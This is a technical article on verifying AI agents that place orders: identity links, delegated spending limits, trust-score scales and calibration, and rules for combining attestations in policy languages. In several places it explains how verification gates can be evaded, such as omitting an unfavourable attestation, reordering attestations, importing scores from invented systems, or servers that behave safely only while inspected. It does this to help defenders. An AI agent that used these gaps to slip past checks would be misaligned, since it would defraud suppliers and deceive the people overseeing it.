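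Whoever signs a link must have authority over both ends of it or have checked both. If key K alone signs "W is my wallet", the signature doesn't prove that K's holder controls W, since anyone can claim a rich wallet. APS passports contain wallet references, but InsumerAPI describes these as only claims of control. The simplest remedy is to have both K and W sign the same challenge.

InsumerAPI can attest the link between W and R. On request it checks whether a wallet owns a given registry entry, or is the wallet that the entry has verified, and signs the wallet address, the registry and the entry number together. With that, the supplier has a complete chain:

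```
accept the bundle as one agent only if:
    the identity proof names K
    K and W have both signed this order's challenge
    the wallet attestation names W
    a current signed link connects W and R
    the trust score names R
```

The fraudster described at the start fails at the second line because they cannot sign with the stranger's wallet. If they use their own wallet instead, they fail at the fourth line because that wallet has no link to the well-regarded agent.

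They could still buy that agent. An ERC-8004 entry is a token that its owner can transfer, and Insumer Model stresses that registration implies no vetting. The registry clears the verified wallet on transfer, but the new owner's wallet passes InsumerAPI's check by owning the entry. A score earned under the previous owner could then support the new owner's order until RNWY revises it. RNWY's second attestation helps because it covers the record of the operator's wallet. InsumerAPI notes that a trusted agent with a little-known operator is a different risk from the same agent with an established one.

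In work on digital identity wallets for people, Verheul describes another kind of link, a "proof of association", which shows that two keys sit in the same secure hardware without identifying the device. On a phone with one owner, this is good evidence that both keys belong to the same person. A data centre might keep the keys of thousands of agents in one secure module, so the proof would be much weaker evidence that two keys there belong to the same agent.

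The repository is the hardest subject to link to the agent. An operator can sign a statement that its agent runs the code in a certain repository, but the supplier cannot see what code is running.

### Whom the agent acts for, and within what limits

When an invoice goes unpaid, the supplier needs a buyer to pursue. Zagidulin and Caballero argue that an agent's own identifier can never identify the responsible party, partly because some agents exist for only seconds. The chain of links must therefore lead to the person or company that gave the agent its task.

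Possession of a key does not prove that every attestation is about the same agent. *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) treats the organisation behind an agent, the live agent and the authority delegated to it as separate claims, each needing its own check. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) adds human approval of the specific action. An agent with the right key and a valid delegation must still be refused if the supplier requires a person's approval and that approval is missing or covers a different order. Evidence that a person was at the computer does not count as approval.

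A mandate in Kroehl's format sets limits, names the agent, and should also name the principal. His sample mandate limits each transaction to 500 dollars, so a supplier shown it would refuse the 4,000-dollar order. A relying party that doesn't understand one of the limits must reject the mandate unless the issuer has marked that limit as optional.

Authority often passes through several hands. Suppose a buyer lets its purchasing agent spend 10,000 dollars an order, and the agent hands the job to a second agent with a limit of 3,000. If each step can only narrow the authority, the limit that applies is the smallest one in the chain:

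limit = min(10,000, 3,000) = 3,000 dollars

The second agent cannot place the 4,000-dollar order, although the first could have. Rampalli applies the same rule to time, so the chain expires as soon as any link does. The supplier has to verify every signature in the chain, because an intermediate agent could otherwise raise its own limit.

InsumerAPI can check delegations recorded in a particular blockchain format. A result of `met: true` means, among other things, that the principal authorised this wallet and had not revoked the authority at the time of the check. Spending limits do not affect the result, though they appear beside it unless the caller asks to leave them out. An agent about to spend 4,000 USDC can therefore get `true` for a delegation capped at 1,000. The caller also chooses which principal InsumerAPI should expect, so a fraudster could delegate authority from one of their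 own wallets to another and get a genuine `true`. The supplier has to confirm that the principal is the buyer and compare the limits with the order.

### When the agent changes

An operator can switch its agent to a cheaper model, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a new tool in an afternoon. The agent's key, wallet, registry entry and score all stay the same. In the March format, none of the fields the four providers sign identifies the model, the instructions or the tools.

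Providers limit the damage by letting attestations lapse or by repeating their assessments, but at very different intervals.

| Attestation | Interval | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| InsumerAPI, delegation | Valid for 5 minutes | The buyer withdraws the agent's authority two minutes after the check |
| InsumerAPI, wallet | Valid for 30 minutes | The wallet pays another seller ten minutes after the check |
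| RNWY, trust score | Valid for 24 hours by default | The operator installs a worse model in the morning and orders go wrong by noon |
| AgentGraph, security grade | New scan every Sunday at 02:00 UTC | Someone adds a malicious library on Sunday at 03:00, and the next scheduled scan is 6 days and 23 hours away |

The intervals also mean that the providers may have assessed different versions of the agent. AgentGraph may have scanned the code on Sunday, RNWY may have updated its score on Tuesday after the operator changed the instructions, and the agent may place the order on Wednesday using a new model. In that case, every attestation names the right subject and is still valid, but no provider has assessed the version of the agent that is placing the order.

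Shorter validity would help with the wallet and the delegation, because a new check reads the current state. It helps much less with a record of past conduct. Suppose an agent completed 490 of 500 jobs, a rate of 98%. Its operator then changes the model, and the agent completes only 10 of the next 20. If the provider counts all jobs equally, the new rate is

(490 + 10) / (500 + 20) = 96.2%

Even if a provider signed that figure a second before the order arrived, it would not show that the agent now fails half the time. The supplier would learn more from the results since the agent last changed, if the provider knew when that was and published those results separately.

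A fresh answer to the challenge doesn't reveal the change either. Bu distinguishes a message's freshness, which a challenge establishes, from an authority's current status, which requires a validity period or a revocation check. Zagidulin and Caballero found that every authorisation system they surveyed needed some online lookup to detect a revocation. But an operator that changes its agent's model revokes nothing, so the lookup would still show the agent in good standing.

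Providers could expose changes by signing a hash of the agent's configuration, including the model version, the instructions and the list of tools. The supplier could then ask for the current hash and ignore any score tied to an older one. This works better against careless operators than dishonest ones, because operators would normally report their own hashes. An operator that rents its model from another company may also not know when that company changes the model.

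Special hardware could make the report harder to fake. Rampalli's July draft includes a design, contributed by other participants in the discussion, for a key that works only while certain conditions hold, such as the machine being unaltered and the program being genuine. If a condition fails, the agent can't answer new challenges, though connections already open may continue. The contributors had demonstrated this for a person present at a machine but had not yet built the version for programs. Even a finished version might check only the agent's own machine, and many agents send their questions to a model running elsewhere.

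When an agent changes often, the supplier has better reason to rely on the buyer's mandate than on the agent's score. The score may describe an earlier version's work, but the mandate covers a $4,000 order within its limits regardless of which model placed it.

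## Translating scores and verdicts that mean different things

After checking the signatures and confirming that every attestation is about the same agent, the supplier still has to interpret the answers, which might be 780, 78, B and HOLD. Converting them all to one scale can mislead, because providers use similar numbers and words for different things. One published conversion ranks an agent that its provider has flagged above an agent the provider knows nothing about.

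### Scales and verdicts in use

Microsoft's AgentMesh draft divides its 0 to 1000 scale into five tiers. "Verified partner" starts at 900, "trusted" at 700, "standard" at 500 and "probationary" at 300, and lower scores are "untrusted". In version 0.9 of its technical specification, MolTrust (2026) scores agents from 0 to 100 and adds a letter grade, with A starting at 80, B at 60, C at 40 and D at 20. It also offers developers a separate reputation score from 1 to 5.

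Labels differ as much as scales do. AgentLair (2026), a company that monitors agents' behaviour, published a sample record that labels a score of 78 "junior". In *Behavioral trust scoring for multi-agent conversations*, a discussion about the agent framework AutoGen, a developer proposed using scores from the Dominion Observatory, which rates servers that agents call. A server would get PASS at 60 or more, FAIL below 40 and UNCERTAIN in between. The table shows what a score 78% of the way up each scale would mean.

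| Scale | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AgentMesh | 780 | "Trusted", the second of five tiers |
| MolTrust | 78 | B, a good record but in few fields |
| MolTrust score converted to an APS grade | 78 | Grade 3, the highest |
| AgentLair's sample | 78 | "Junior" |
| Dominion Observatory, as proposed for AutoGen | 78 | PASS |

The lowest scores are the hardest to interpret. Microsoft's "untrusted" tier includes both agents that nobody has verified and agents that have lost their standing. MolTrust's F means "insufficient data or flags present". MolTrust also gives wallets without a registered agent a provisional score of 25 to 40. A wallet that has never made a transaction gets 25, which would be a D, so it can rank above a registered agent with a bad record.

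Verdicts in words are no easier to compare. ThoughtProof returns UNCERTAIN about a piece of reasoning, while the AutoGen proposal uses the same word for a server with a middling score. MolTrust also has a check for actions that are dangerous in a particular order, such as deleting a backup before exporting the data. The check returns SAFE, WARN or BLOCK, but in the phase that version 0.9 describes as current, BLOCK only creates a record and doesn't stop the action.

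### Why two scores of 80 can carry different risks

A score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that an order will go well. MolTrust calculates its score mainly from endorsements by other agents:

score = 0.6 × direct + 0.3 × propagated + 0.1 × diversity + interaction bonus − Sybil penalty

The direct part averages the endorsements, giving more weight to recent ones and to endorsers with high scores. The propagated part is the endorsers' own average score, and the diversity part gives 5 points for each field of activity, up to 20. Suppose three agents with scores of 80 each give a new agent a full-strength endorsement in one field today. Its score is

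0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 5 = 84.5

The agent gets an A even without the interaction bonus, which adds half a point for each job record signed by both parties and 0.2 points for each record signed by one, up to 10 points. The bonus ignores outcomes, so twenty failed jobs add as much as twenty completed ones. MolTrust recommends publishing a measure of consistency beside the score, but that measure depends only on how much the outcomes vary, so an agent that fails every job gets a perfect 1.0. MolTrust calls the model illustrative and plans a bonus that would take outcomes into account.

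Other providers' formulas measure different things. The Internet-Draft *TrustChain Trust* (2026) derives connectivity, integrity and diversity from a network of past dealings and multiplies them. If each factor runs from 0 to 1, an agent with 0.93 on all three scores about 0.80, and so does an agent with 0.80 on integrity and 1 on the other two. The supplier might accept the first agent and worry about the second.

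Another Internet-Draft, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), uses a scale from 0 to 1 and lets the provider publish a score's components beside the total. It keeps the score separate from how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified, so a weakly verified agent can still score high. This would help the supplier see why two scores differ, but not what either score implies about a 4,000-dollar order.

Even two providers with the same formula can give scores that predict different things. One may have watched agents buy 5-dollar data files, while the other watched them order machine parts. A score of 80 from the first is weak evidence that an agent will pay a 4,000-dollar invoice.

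### Calibrating a score against outcomes

The supplier can find out what a score predicts by comparing past scores with what happened afterwards. This is called calibration, and it works as follows:

1. The supplier defines a bad outcome, for example that the buyer has not paid within 60 days.
2. For each order, it saves the provider, the score at the time of the decision and the amount.
3. After 60 days, it records whether the outcome was bad.
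4. It groups the orders by provider and score, then divides the number of bad outcomes by the number of orders in each group.

The results might look like this, with invented figures for two providers:

| Score | Provider C | Provider D |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 4 bad out of 400 (1%) | 9 bad out of 300 (3%) |
| 80–89 | 10 bad out of 500 (2%) | 36 bad out of 400 (9%) |
| 70–79 | 15 bad out of 250 (6%) | 40 bad out of 200 (20%) |

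An agent with 75 from provider C is a better risk here than one with 85 from provider D. The supplier can also compare the rates with its own costs. If it earns 600 dollars on a good order and loses goods worth 3,400 dollars on a bad one, it breaks even when the probability p of a bad outcome satisfies

600 × (1 − p) = 3,400 × p, so p = 15%

On these figures alone, the supplier could accept every group except provider D's 70–79. It would not need to convert D's scores to C's scale, because it would compare the rates directly.

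Calibration requires many orders. If 30 orders in a group all go well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be almost 10%, because a group with that rate would produce 30 good orders in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 2% with the same confidence, the supplier needs about 150 orders, all good.

The supplier also doesn't learn whether the orders it refuses would have been paid. If it has always required a score of 70, it has no results for agents that score 60. It could accept some small orders from such agents as a test, but an agent that pays for 50 dollars of screws may still default on 4,000 dollars of parts.

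Agents and servers can also exploit a known threshold. One participant in the AutoGen discussion reported that some servers returned safe results during inspection, then changed their behaviour once the client had committed to a paid call. The supplier should therefore calibrate large orders separately if it has enough of them.

A provider may also change its formula, which makes the old results unreliable. MolTrust's signed response includes the version of its scoring method, so the supplier can start a new table when the version changes.

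None of these providers seems to have published a calibration table for its trust score. AgentLair's sample gives a confidence of 0.85 beside the score of 78, but a confidence value helps only if the provider explains what it is confident about. The closest MolTrust comes is FlagScore, which measures how often its warnings about unusual activity in prediction markets turned out to be right:

FlagScore = (confirmed + 0.5 × partly confirmed + 0.25 × inconclusive) / all warnings

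FlagScore compares predictions with outcomes, but for markets rather than agents, and it doesn't count the cases MolTrust missed. If every warning proved inconclusive, FlagScore would still be 0.25.

### A shared vocabulary

The agent-governance-vocabulary project deals with the simpler problem of providers using different names for the same things. It defines canonical names for about 50 things, such as fields, kinds of attestation and decisions. Its *Proposal* lists six systems, including APS and MolTrust. Each system contributes one mapping file, called a crosswalk, that links its own names to the canonical ones, and is not asked to rename anything in its software.

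A contributor has to support each mapping with a source, such as a section of a specification or a live response from the provider's server. If a system does not match a canonical term, the file should contain `no_mapping` and a reason. The *Proposal* says "Forced mappings hide exactly the differences" the vocabulary is meant to show.

The mapping file that kenneives contributed for AgentGraph follows this rule strictly. It lists one exact match, `security_posture`, and marks everything else `no_mapping`. APS's `passport_grade` is easy to mistake for an equivalent of AgentGraph's grades, but it applies to agents rather than code.

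Even the exact match needed a correction. The project's reviewer noticed that the file listed a single `score`, while AgentGraph's live service returned a `trust_score` and a `security_score`. The contributor agreed and planned to fix this in a later version. Until then, a programmer relying on the file could not tell which score to read.

The vocabulary also has five canonical decisions: `permit`, `deny`, `conditional`, `defer` and `step_up`, which means that the action needs stronger authentication. A programmer might be tempted to match other systems' verdicts to them as follows:

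| Verdict | Tempting match | What the match would lose |
|---|---|---|
| APS: narrow | `conditional` | Nothing, if the reduced limits come with it |
| ThoughtProof: ALLOW | `permit` | ThoughtProof judged the reasoning, not the agent's authority to spend |
| ThoughtProof: HOLD | `defer` | Whether the agent needs more evidence or a person's approval |
| ThoughtProof: UNCERTAIN | `defer` | The difference between UNCERTAIN and HOLD |
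| ThoughtProof: DISSENT | `deny` | The reviewing models objected, but the buyer did not forbid the order |

For ThoughtProof, `no_mapping` would be the safer entry, and the supplier could write its own rule for each of the four verdicts.

Using the same names for scores does not make the scores comparable. The vocabulary defines `trust_floor` as the minimum trust score required but does not specify a scale. A floor of 60 means at least a B from MolTrust. In AgentMesh, it would admit most of the "untrusted" tier, and on a scale from 0 to 1 it would reject every agent.

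### The A2A trust header

Some developers have tried to put different providers' answers into one set of fields. A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that lets agents built by different companies exchange messages and tasks. The code contribution *a2a-trust-header* implements a proposed header, `x-agent-trust`, which would carry trust information about an agent. A2A does not seem to have adopted the header.

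The contribution includes a verifier that reads data from both APS and MolTrust. MolTrust's samples already contain the header's five fields, but these samples are placeholders that the APS side wrote and MolTrust is supposed to replace with real data. APS's own data has a different structure, so the verifier has to construct most of the fields.

| Field | Intended content | What the verifier uses for APS |
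|---|---|---|
| `trust_level` | A whole number from 0 to 4 | The word in the last attestation, converted to a number |
| `attestation_count` | How many attestations the issuer has accumulated | How many are in the data it received |
| `last_verified` | The time of the last verification | The time of the last attestation in the list |
| `evidence_bundle` | The address of the full evidence | An address at APS's own server |
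| `delegation_chain_root` | A hash or address for the chain of authority | The value APS supplied |

For the trust level, the verifier turns "unknown" and "revoked" into 0, "flagged" into 1, "developing" into 2 and "trusted" into 4. No APS word becomes 3, and any word that the verifier doesn't recognise becomes 0. A relying party that sets a minimum level would accept these agents:

| Minimum level | APS agents accepted |
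|---|---|
| 0 | All |
| 1 | Flagged, developing and trusted |
| 2 | Developing and trusted |
| 3 or 4 | Trusted |

No minimum score lets the supplier accept unknown agents while refusing flagged ones. But the supplier may well want to do that for small orders, since an unknown agent may just be new, while a provider has usually flagged an agent for a reason. Ranking unknown agents below flagged ones would make sense if the score measured how much the provider knows about an agent, but a relying party will probably read it as a measure of safety. MolTrust's own scale can rank unknown agents higher, giving 25 to an unused, unregistered wallet and less than 20 to a flagged agent.

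Merging "revoked" with "unknown" loses even more information. The contribution describes 0 as "unverified / newly issued", so an agent whose provider has withdrawn its trust looks like a new one.

The same number can also mean different things for the two providers. One MolTrust sample shows an agent falling from level 4 to 3 and then to 2 because of a confirmed policy violation. An APS agent at level 2 is "developing". The supplier might try a small order with the APS agent, but probably not with the MolTrust agent.

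The number of attestations does not help tell them apart. In the same sample, it rises from 2 to 6 as the agent's standing falls. For APS, a warning adds one to the count, just as a favourable attestation does.

Another problem is that the code takes the last attestation in the list without comparing dates, although the contribution's documentation says the time given is that of the most recent one. An agent with an old "trusted" attestation and a newer "flagged" one could put the old one last and get level 4, and both signatures would still be valid. The verifier should sort the attestations by their signed dates or, better, examine all of them, since a newer favourable attestation from one issuer does not cancel another issuer's warning.

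### Keeping the original verdict

The proposed header allows extra fields, so a provider can send its original verdict beside the number. But the verifier keeps only the five standard fields when it builds its summary, so a relying party has to read the original verdict separately and check that a signature covers it. In APS data, the verdict is already inside the signed attestation. In MolTrust's samples, the signature covers most added fields.

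The supplier could store each answer like this:

```
provider:      APS
about:         the agent placing the order
original:      "flagged"
signed_time:   2026-11-30 09:14 UTC
converted_to:  1
conversion:    a2a-trust-header, April 2026
evidence:      the complete signed attestation
```

Its rules can then use the word instead of the number:

| Original word | The supplier's response |
|---|---|
| trusted | Treat as favourable |
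| developing | Treat as favourable for orders up to 500 dollars |
| unknown | Refer to a person, or ask for payment in advance |
| flagged or revoked | Refuse |
| Any other word | Refer to a person and alert the developers |

The last rule matters if a provider changes its labels. If APS replaced "trusted" with "established", the verifier would convert the new word to 0, and the supplier would start turning away good customers for no obvious reason. The supplier could find the problem quickly if its records included the original word.

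Some answers contain more information than a single number can express. A participant in the AutoGen discussion suggested a decision called ALLOW_WITH_LIMITS, which would come with a maximum payment of 2.00, permission to search but not to buy, and a reason. A relying party that reduced this to level 2 would have to guess the limits. The developer behind the original proposal agreed that a plain PASS or FAIL was too blunt.

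### Importing a score into MolTrust

MolTrust lets an agent bring a score from another system. The relying party doesn't have to convert the score, but it also can't see how MolTrust converted it. The rules below come from version 0.9, published in June 2026. MolTrust's *Publications* page lists version 0.10, from October, as current, and the only new feature it mentions is leak detection.

To import a score into MolTrust, an agent links its identifier in the other system to its MolTrust identifier. It then submits the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the other system's name and a signature from the linked wallet. The listed requirements do not include a signature from the provider that calculated the score. MolTrust states that it does not validate claims about the external system, and the agent can enter any name for it. An agent could therefore submit a score of 0.99 from a system it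 had invented. MolTrust accepts only one score from each system, but the agent could submit more by inventing other names.

The formula for the conversion is:

mapped score = min(100, external score × 100 × 0.3)

For an external score of 0.83, this gives 24.9, which would be a D, but MolTrust's example for the same score shows 91.5, which would be an A. The text describes the scaling as logarithmic, but the formula is a multiplication that can never give more than 30. Calculating 50 + 50 × 0.83 does give 91.5, and would suit an external scale from −1 to 1, but the specification doesn't mention such a scale.

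The factor of 0.3 is also ambiguous. MolTrust calls it the weight of an external endorsement compared with 1.0 for one of its own, which suggests a weighted average. An agent with a MolTrust score of 70 and an external score of 83 would then get

(1 × 70 + 0.3 × 83) / 1.3 = 73.0

But if a programmer first converted 83 to 24.9 and then applied the weight as well, the result would be

(1 × 70 + 0.3 × 24.9) / 1.3 = 59.6

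With the second method, the agent's good record elsewhere would lower its grade from B to C. The main scoring formula has no term for imported scores, so it does not show which method MolTrust uses.

Imported scores have a half-life of 45 days, compared with 90 days for MolTrust's own. The specification prints no decay formula for them, but with the usual meaning of half-life, the weight after t days is

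weight = 0.3 × 0.5^(t / 45)

| Age | Imported score | MolTrust's own, with a 90-day half-life | MolTrust's own, by its endorsement formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0.300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45 days | 0.150 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 90 days | 0.075 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The last two columns differ because MolTrust's formula for endorsements, exp(−0.005 × days), halves their weight after about 139 days instead of 90.

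The decay should reduce the weight of an old score, not the score itself. If the decay halved the score every 45 days, an external score of 83 would fall to about 21 after 90 days, and the agent would appear to have a poor record even though nothing had gone wrong.

MolTrust warns that moving scores between systems with different scoring models offers "a format guarantee, not a semantic guarantee". Software can read the imported number, but it may not mean the same thing in the new system. MolTrust also tells relying parties to treat trust scores as one input to their decisions, never as authoritative verdicts. A supplier that wants to use an agent's record from another system would do better to get the signed score from the provider that calculated it and calibrate that score separately.

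## Choosing the rule that combines the answers

Once the supplier can read each answer, it must combine them into one decision. For the 4,000-dollar order, the identity proof and the policy decision might be favourable and the trust score poor. The gate's combination rule then determines whether the goods ship. The right rule depends mainly on whether the answers address different questions or the same one.

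### Five common rules

Suppose n providers each give an answer that the supplier classes as favourable or unfavourable. It could use any of these rules:

- An AND gate accepts the order only if all n answers are favourable.
- An OR gate accepts it if at least one answer is favourable.
- A k-of-n rule accepts it if at least k answers are favourable. AND is the case k = n, and OR is the case k = 1.
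- A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and accepts the order if the total reaches a threshold.
- A veto refuses the order if any provider objects, and otherwise accepts it.

| Rule | Two favourable, one unfavourable | Two favourable, one missing |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Refuse | Refuse |
| OR | Accept | Accept |
| 2-of-3 | Accept | Accept |
| Weighted average | Depends on the scores and weights | Depends on what replaces the missing score |
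| Veto | Refuse | Accept |

The AND gate and the veto differ only when an answer is missing. An agent that delivers its own bundle can therefore escape a veto by leaving out the objection.

Developers who mean to build an AND gate can create a veto by mistake. For example, Gloo documents the checks that its Forge system runs before an agent may act. One of them validates the agent's identity credentials "when present", so an agent without credentials seems to pass that check.

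### Different questions and repeated questions

The supplier needs good answers to separate questions about the agent's identity, permission and past conduct, so AND is the natural rule for combining the answers.

If three providers all score the agent's past conduct, they are giving three opinions on one question. The supplier could accept two favourable opinions out of three, or average the scores, instead of requiring all three to be favourable (AND), which is often expensive.

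Many gates need both kinds of combination. Defakto's *Agent Attestation Methods* describes a working example, although its "agents" are infrastructure programs that log in to a server rather than AI agents. Each policy lists checks that a program must pass together, such as a Kubernetes token and an Amazon cloud identity. An administrator can write several policies, and a program gets in by satisfying any one of them. The supplier could write a similar rule:

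```
accept if
    (a valid KYAPay token or a principal-attested APS passport)
    and the policy decision permits this order
    and at least 2 of 3 records are favourable
```

The "or" in the second line is convenient for customers, but it lets an agent choose whichever identity provider is easier to fool. The supplier should accept alternatives only if it would be willing to rely on each one alone.

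### How a weighted average hides a failed check

Suppose the supplier gives identity and permission a weight of 0.3 each and the record a weight of 0.4, and accepts any total of at least 65. An agent fails the identity check, has a favourable policy decision and has a trust score of 95. Its total is

0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 = 68

The supplier ships the goods without knowing who ordered them. Microsoft's AgentMesh formula had a similar problem, since an agent with no points for policy compliance could still score 750 out of 1000.

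Changing the weights helps less than one might expect. If a failed check has weight w, perfect answers to everything else still give 100 × (1 − w). For a failure always to block the order at threshold T, the weight has to satisfy

w > 1 − T/100

With a threshold of 65, a weighted average of three checks can't ensure that an agent fails if it scores zero on any one of them. Each weight would have to exceed 0.35, which is impossible because the weights add up to 1. A threshold of 70 with equal weights does ensure this, since an agent with one zero can reach only 66.7. But an agent with perfect scores for identity and permission and a score of 15 for its record would still pass with 71.7. With nine equally weighted checks, the threshold would have to be above 88.9 to fail every agent that scores zero on one check.

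Some scoring systems avoid averaging for this reason. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes Know Your Agents, an open-source system and a different project from Skyfire's KYAPay. It gives agents a risk score from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The system counts only the most sensitive kind of data the agent handles when it scores data sensitivity. It adds the risks from different capabilities together, because an agent that can both run code and use a command shell is more dangerous than one that can do only one.

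KYA also multiplies the total when certain risks occur together. In one of Quadri's test cases, a multiplier of 1.5 raises the score of an agent that runs code and takes input from users from 63 to 94, which moves it from "high" to "critical". Multipliers are never below 1, and together they can at most double the score. In a test with six sample agents, they moved two into a higher risk band. The default weights rest partly on expert judgment, and Quadri leaves their calibration against real deployments to future work. Evidence such as audits can also lower the total, so good points can still offset bad ones to some extent.

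A weighted average is more defensible when the providers' scores estimate the same thing. If calibration shows that one provider's score implies a 2% chance of non-payment and another's implies 9%, their equally weighted average, 5.5%, is a reasonable estimate. Averaging an identity check with a trust score doesn't produce an estimate of anything, because the two measure different things.

### Error rates when every provider answers the same question

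Let a be the probability that one provider wrongly accepts a bad agent, and r the probability that it wrongly refuses a good one. If n providers have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the rates for the whole gate are:

| Rule | False acceptance | False refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AND | a^n | 1 − (1 − r)^n |
| OR | 1 − (1 − a)^n | r^n |
| k-of-n | Σ C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j), for j from k to n | Σ C(n, j) × (1 − r)^j × r^(n − j), for j from 0 to k − 1 |

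C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j providers out of n. Suppose that each of three providers wrongly accepts 10% of bad agents and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones. The 2-of-3 rule accepts a bad agent if exactly two providers are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

It refuses a good agent if at least two providers wrongly refuse it:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

| Rule | Bad agents accepted | Good agents refused |
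|---|---|---|
| One provider alone | 10% | 5% |
| AND | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| OR | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The 2-of-3 rule stops more bad agents and refuses fewer good ones than a single provider does. The AND rule, which requires all three providers to approve, stops almost every bad agent but refuses one good agent in seven. That share rises as providers are added, and with nine it would be 37%.

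The costs from the calibration example show which rule suits the supplier. It earns 600 dollars on a good order and loses 3,400 on a bad one. For 1,000 orders, its profit would be about:

| Rule | If 2% of orders are bad | If 30% of orders are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 520,000 dollars | −600,000 dollars |
| One provider alone | 552,000 dollars | 297,000 dollars |
| AND | 504,000 dollars | 359,000 dollars |
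| 2-of-3 | 582,000 dollars | 388,000 dollars |
| OR | 569,000 dollars | 144,000 dollars |

If 2% of orders are bad, the AND gate earns less than having no gate. It would earn more than the 2-of-3 rule only if about 47% of orders were bad or if, with 2% bad, each bad order lost more than about 147,000 dollars. AND might therefore make sense for a bank that approves large transfers, but not for a parts supplier.

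These figures are a best case. Providers that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes, and an AND gate then lets through far more than 0.1% of bad agents.

### Error rates when the questions differ

The calculation changes if each provider checks something else. Consider an agent with a genuine buyer and a good record whose buyer has limited it to 500 dollars an order. Only the provider of the policy decision is in a position to notice the problem with a 4,000-dollar order. If it misses 10% of such cases, and the other two providers each correctly give a favourable answer 95% of the time, the AND gate accepts the order with probability

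0.95 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.0%

This is far above 0.1%, because the other two providers did not check for this fault. The AND gate is still much better than the alternatives. A 2-of-3 rule would accept 91.2% of these orders, since favourable answers about identity and conduct are enough, and an OR gate would accept 99.8%.

To catch more of these orders, the supplier needs a second check of the agent's permission. More identity proofs or trust scores would add false refusals without addressing the problem.

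### When a provider does not answer

A gate that fails closed also refuses good agents when a provider is down. If each provider is available 99.5% of the time and outages are independent, the probability that all n answers arrive is 0.995^n. Out of 1,000 orders, about 15 would be missing at least one answer with three providers, and about 44 with nine.

A 2-of-3 rule is much more reliable, since at least two answers arrive 99.99% of the time. The agent can also collect some attestations in advance, such as a trust score that is valid for 24 hours and so remains usable during a short outage. This doesn't work for a permit that expires after five seconds.

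### How XACML combines decisions

Companies had to combine decisions from several sources long before AI agents existed. A company's legal, finance and personnel departments may each write rules about who can open a file, and software has to produce one answer from them. The standards body OASIS developed a language for this called XACML. Its successor, also from OASIS, is *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, a draft dated 18 February 2026.

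In ACAL, a rule can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the rule does not cover the request) or Indeterminate (an error prevented an answer). The draft defines five main ways to combine these results, which it calls combining algorithms. Suppose the supplier treats its three attestations as three rules, in the order identity, permission, record. An AND gate would refuse in every case below.

| Algorithm | Permit, Permit, Deny | Permit, Permit, NotApplicable | Permit, Permit, Indeterminate | All NotApplicable |
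|---|---|---|---|---|
| deny-overrides | Deny | Permit | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |
| permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| first-applicable | Permit | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |

Indeterminate in the table means an error that could have hidden either a Permit or a Deny. ACAL tracks which answers an error might have hidden, so if the failed rule could only have returned Permit, deny-overrides ignores the error and returns Permit.

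None of the five rules is an AND gate, which would require a Permit from every provider. Deny-unless-permit works as an OR gate, despite its strict-sounding name, because a single Permit is enough. Deny-overrides lets any Deny veto the request but ignores NotApplicable, so an agent with no record would still be approved if its identity and permission checks returned Permit.

Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms* documents something closer to AND. Under onPermitApplySecond, one policy's decision counts only if another policy has already returned Permit. The supplier could build a full AND gate by nesting it:

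```
deny-unless-permit(
    onPermitApplySecond(identity,
        onPermitApplySecond(permission, record)))
```

The outer deny-unless-permit is necessary because onPermitApplySecond turns a failed identity check into NotApplicable, which other software might not treat as a refusal.

Crampton and Williams (2017) point out in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control* that XACML's standard combining algorithms cannot express every possible combination. Policy writers may therefore choose one that only approximates the rule they want and gives unintended decisions. XACML allows custom algorithms, but each addition gives writers more choices and more opportunities for mistakes.

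### Cedar's prohibitions and errors

Cedar, a newer policy language from Amazon, has only one way of combining policies. It refuses a request if any "forbid" policy is satisfied. Otherwise, it accepts the request if at least one "permit" policy is satisfied and refuses it if none is. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar follows these rules and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies these rules to the tools that AI agents use through Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore service.

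It is easy to build an OR gate in Cedar by mistake. If the supplier writes one permit policy for identity, one for permission and one for the record, an agent needs to satisfy only one of them. To get an AND gate, the supplier has to put all three conditions into the same policy:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"placeOrder", resource)
when {
    context has identity && context.identity == "passed" &&
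    context has permission && context.permission == "permitted" &&
    context has score && context.score >= 70
};
```

Cedar also skips any policy that produces an error. Suppose the supplier has a general policy that permits all orders and another that forbids them unless `context.score >= 70`. If the score is missing, the forbid policy produces an error, Cedar skips it, and the general policy lets the order through. The AND gate above rejects the order in the same situation, because it checks that each answer is present and because no other policy permits the order.

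The Cedar documentation gives a reason for this design. If errors caused refusals, an application that worked well with 100 policies could start refusing every request because of a mistake in the 101st. That concern is sensible for a company's internal software, but a supplier dealing with strangers has more to lose from a prohibition that silently disappears. One Cloud Please suggests testing explicitly for the missing value, or overriding an acceptance whenever Cedar reports an error.

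### Keeping "no answer" apart from "conflicting answers"

The supplier has conflicting evidence if one provider calls an agent reliable and another calls it unreliable, and no evidence if neither provider knows the agent. A gate with only "yes" and "no" has to treat these cases alike, although a person reviewing the order would handle them differently.

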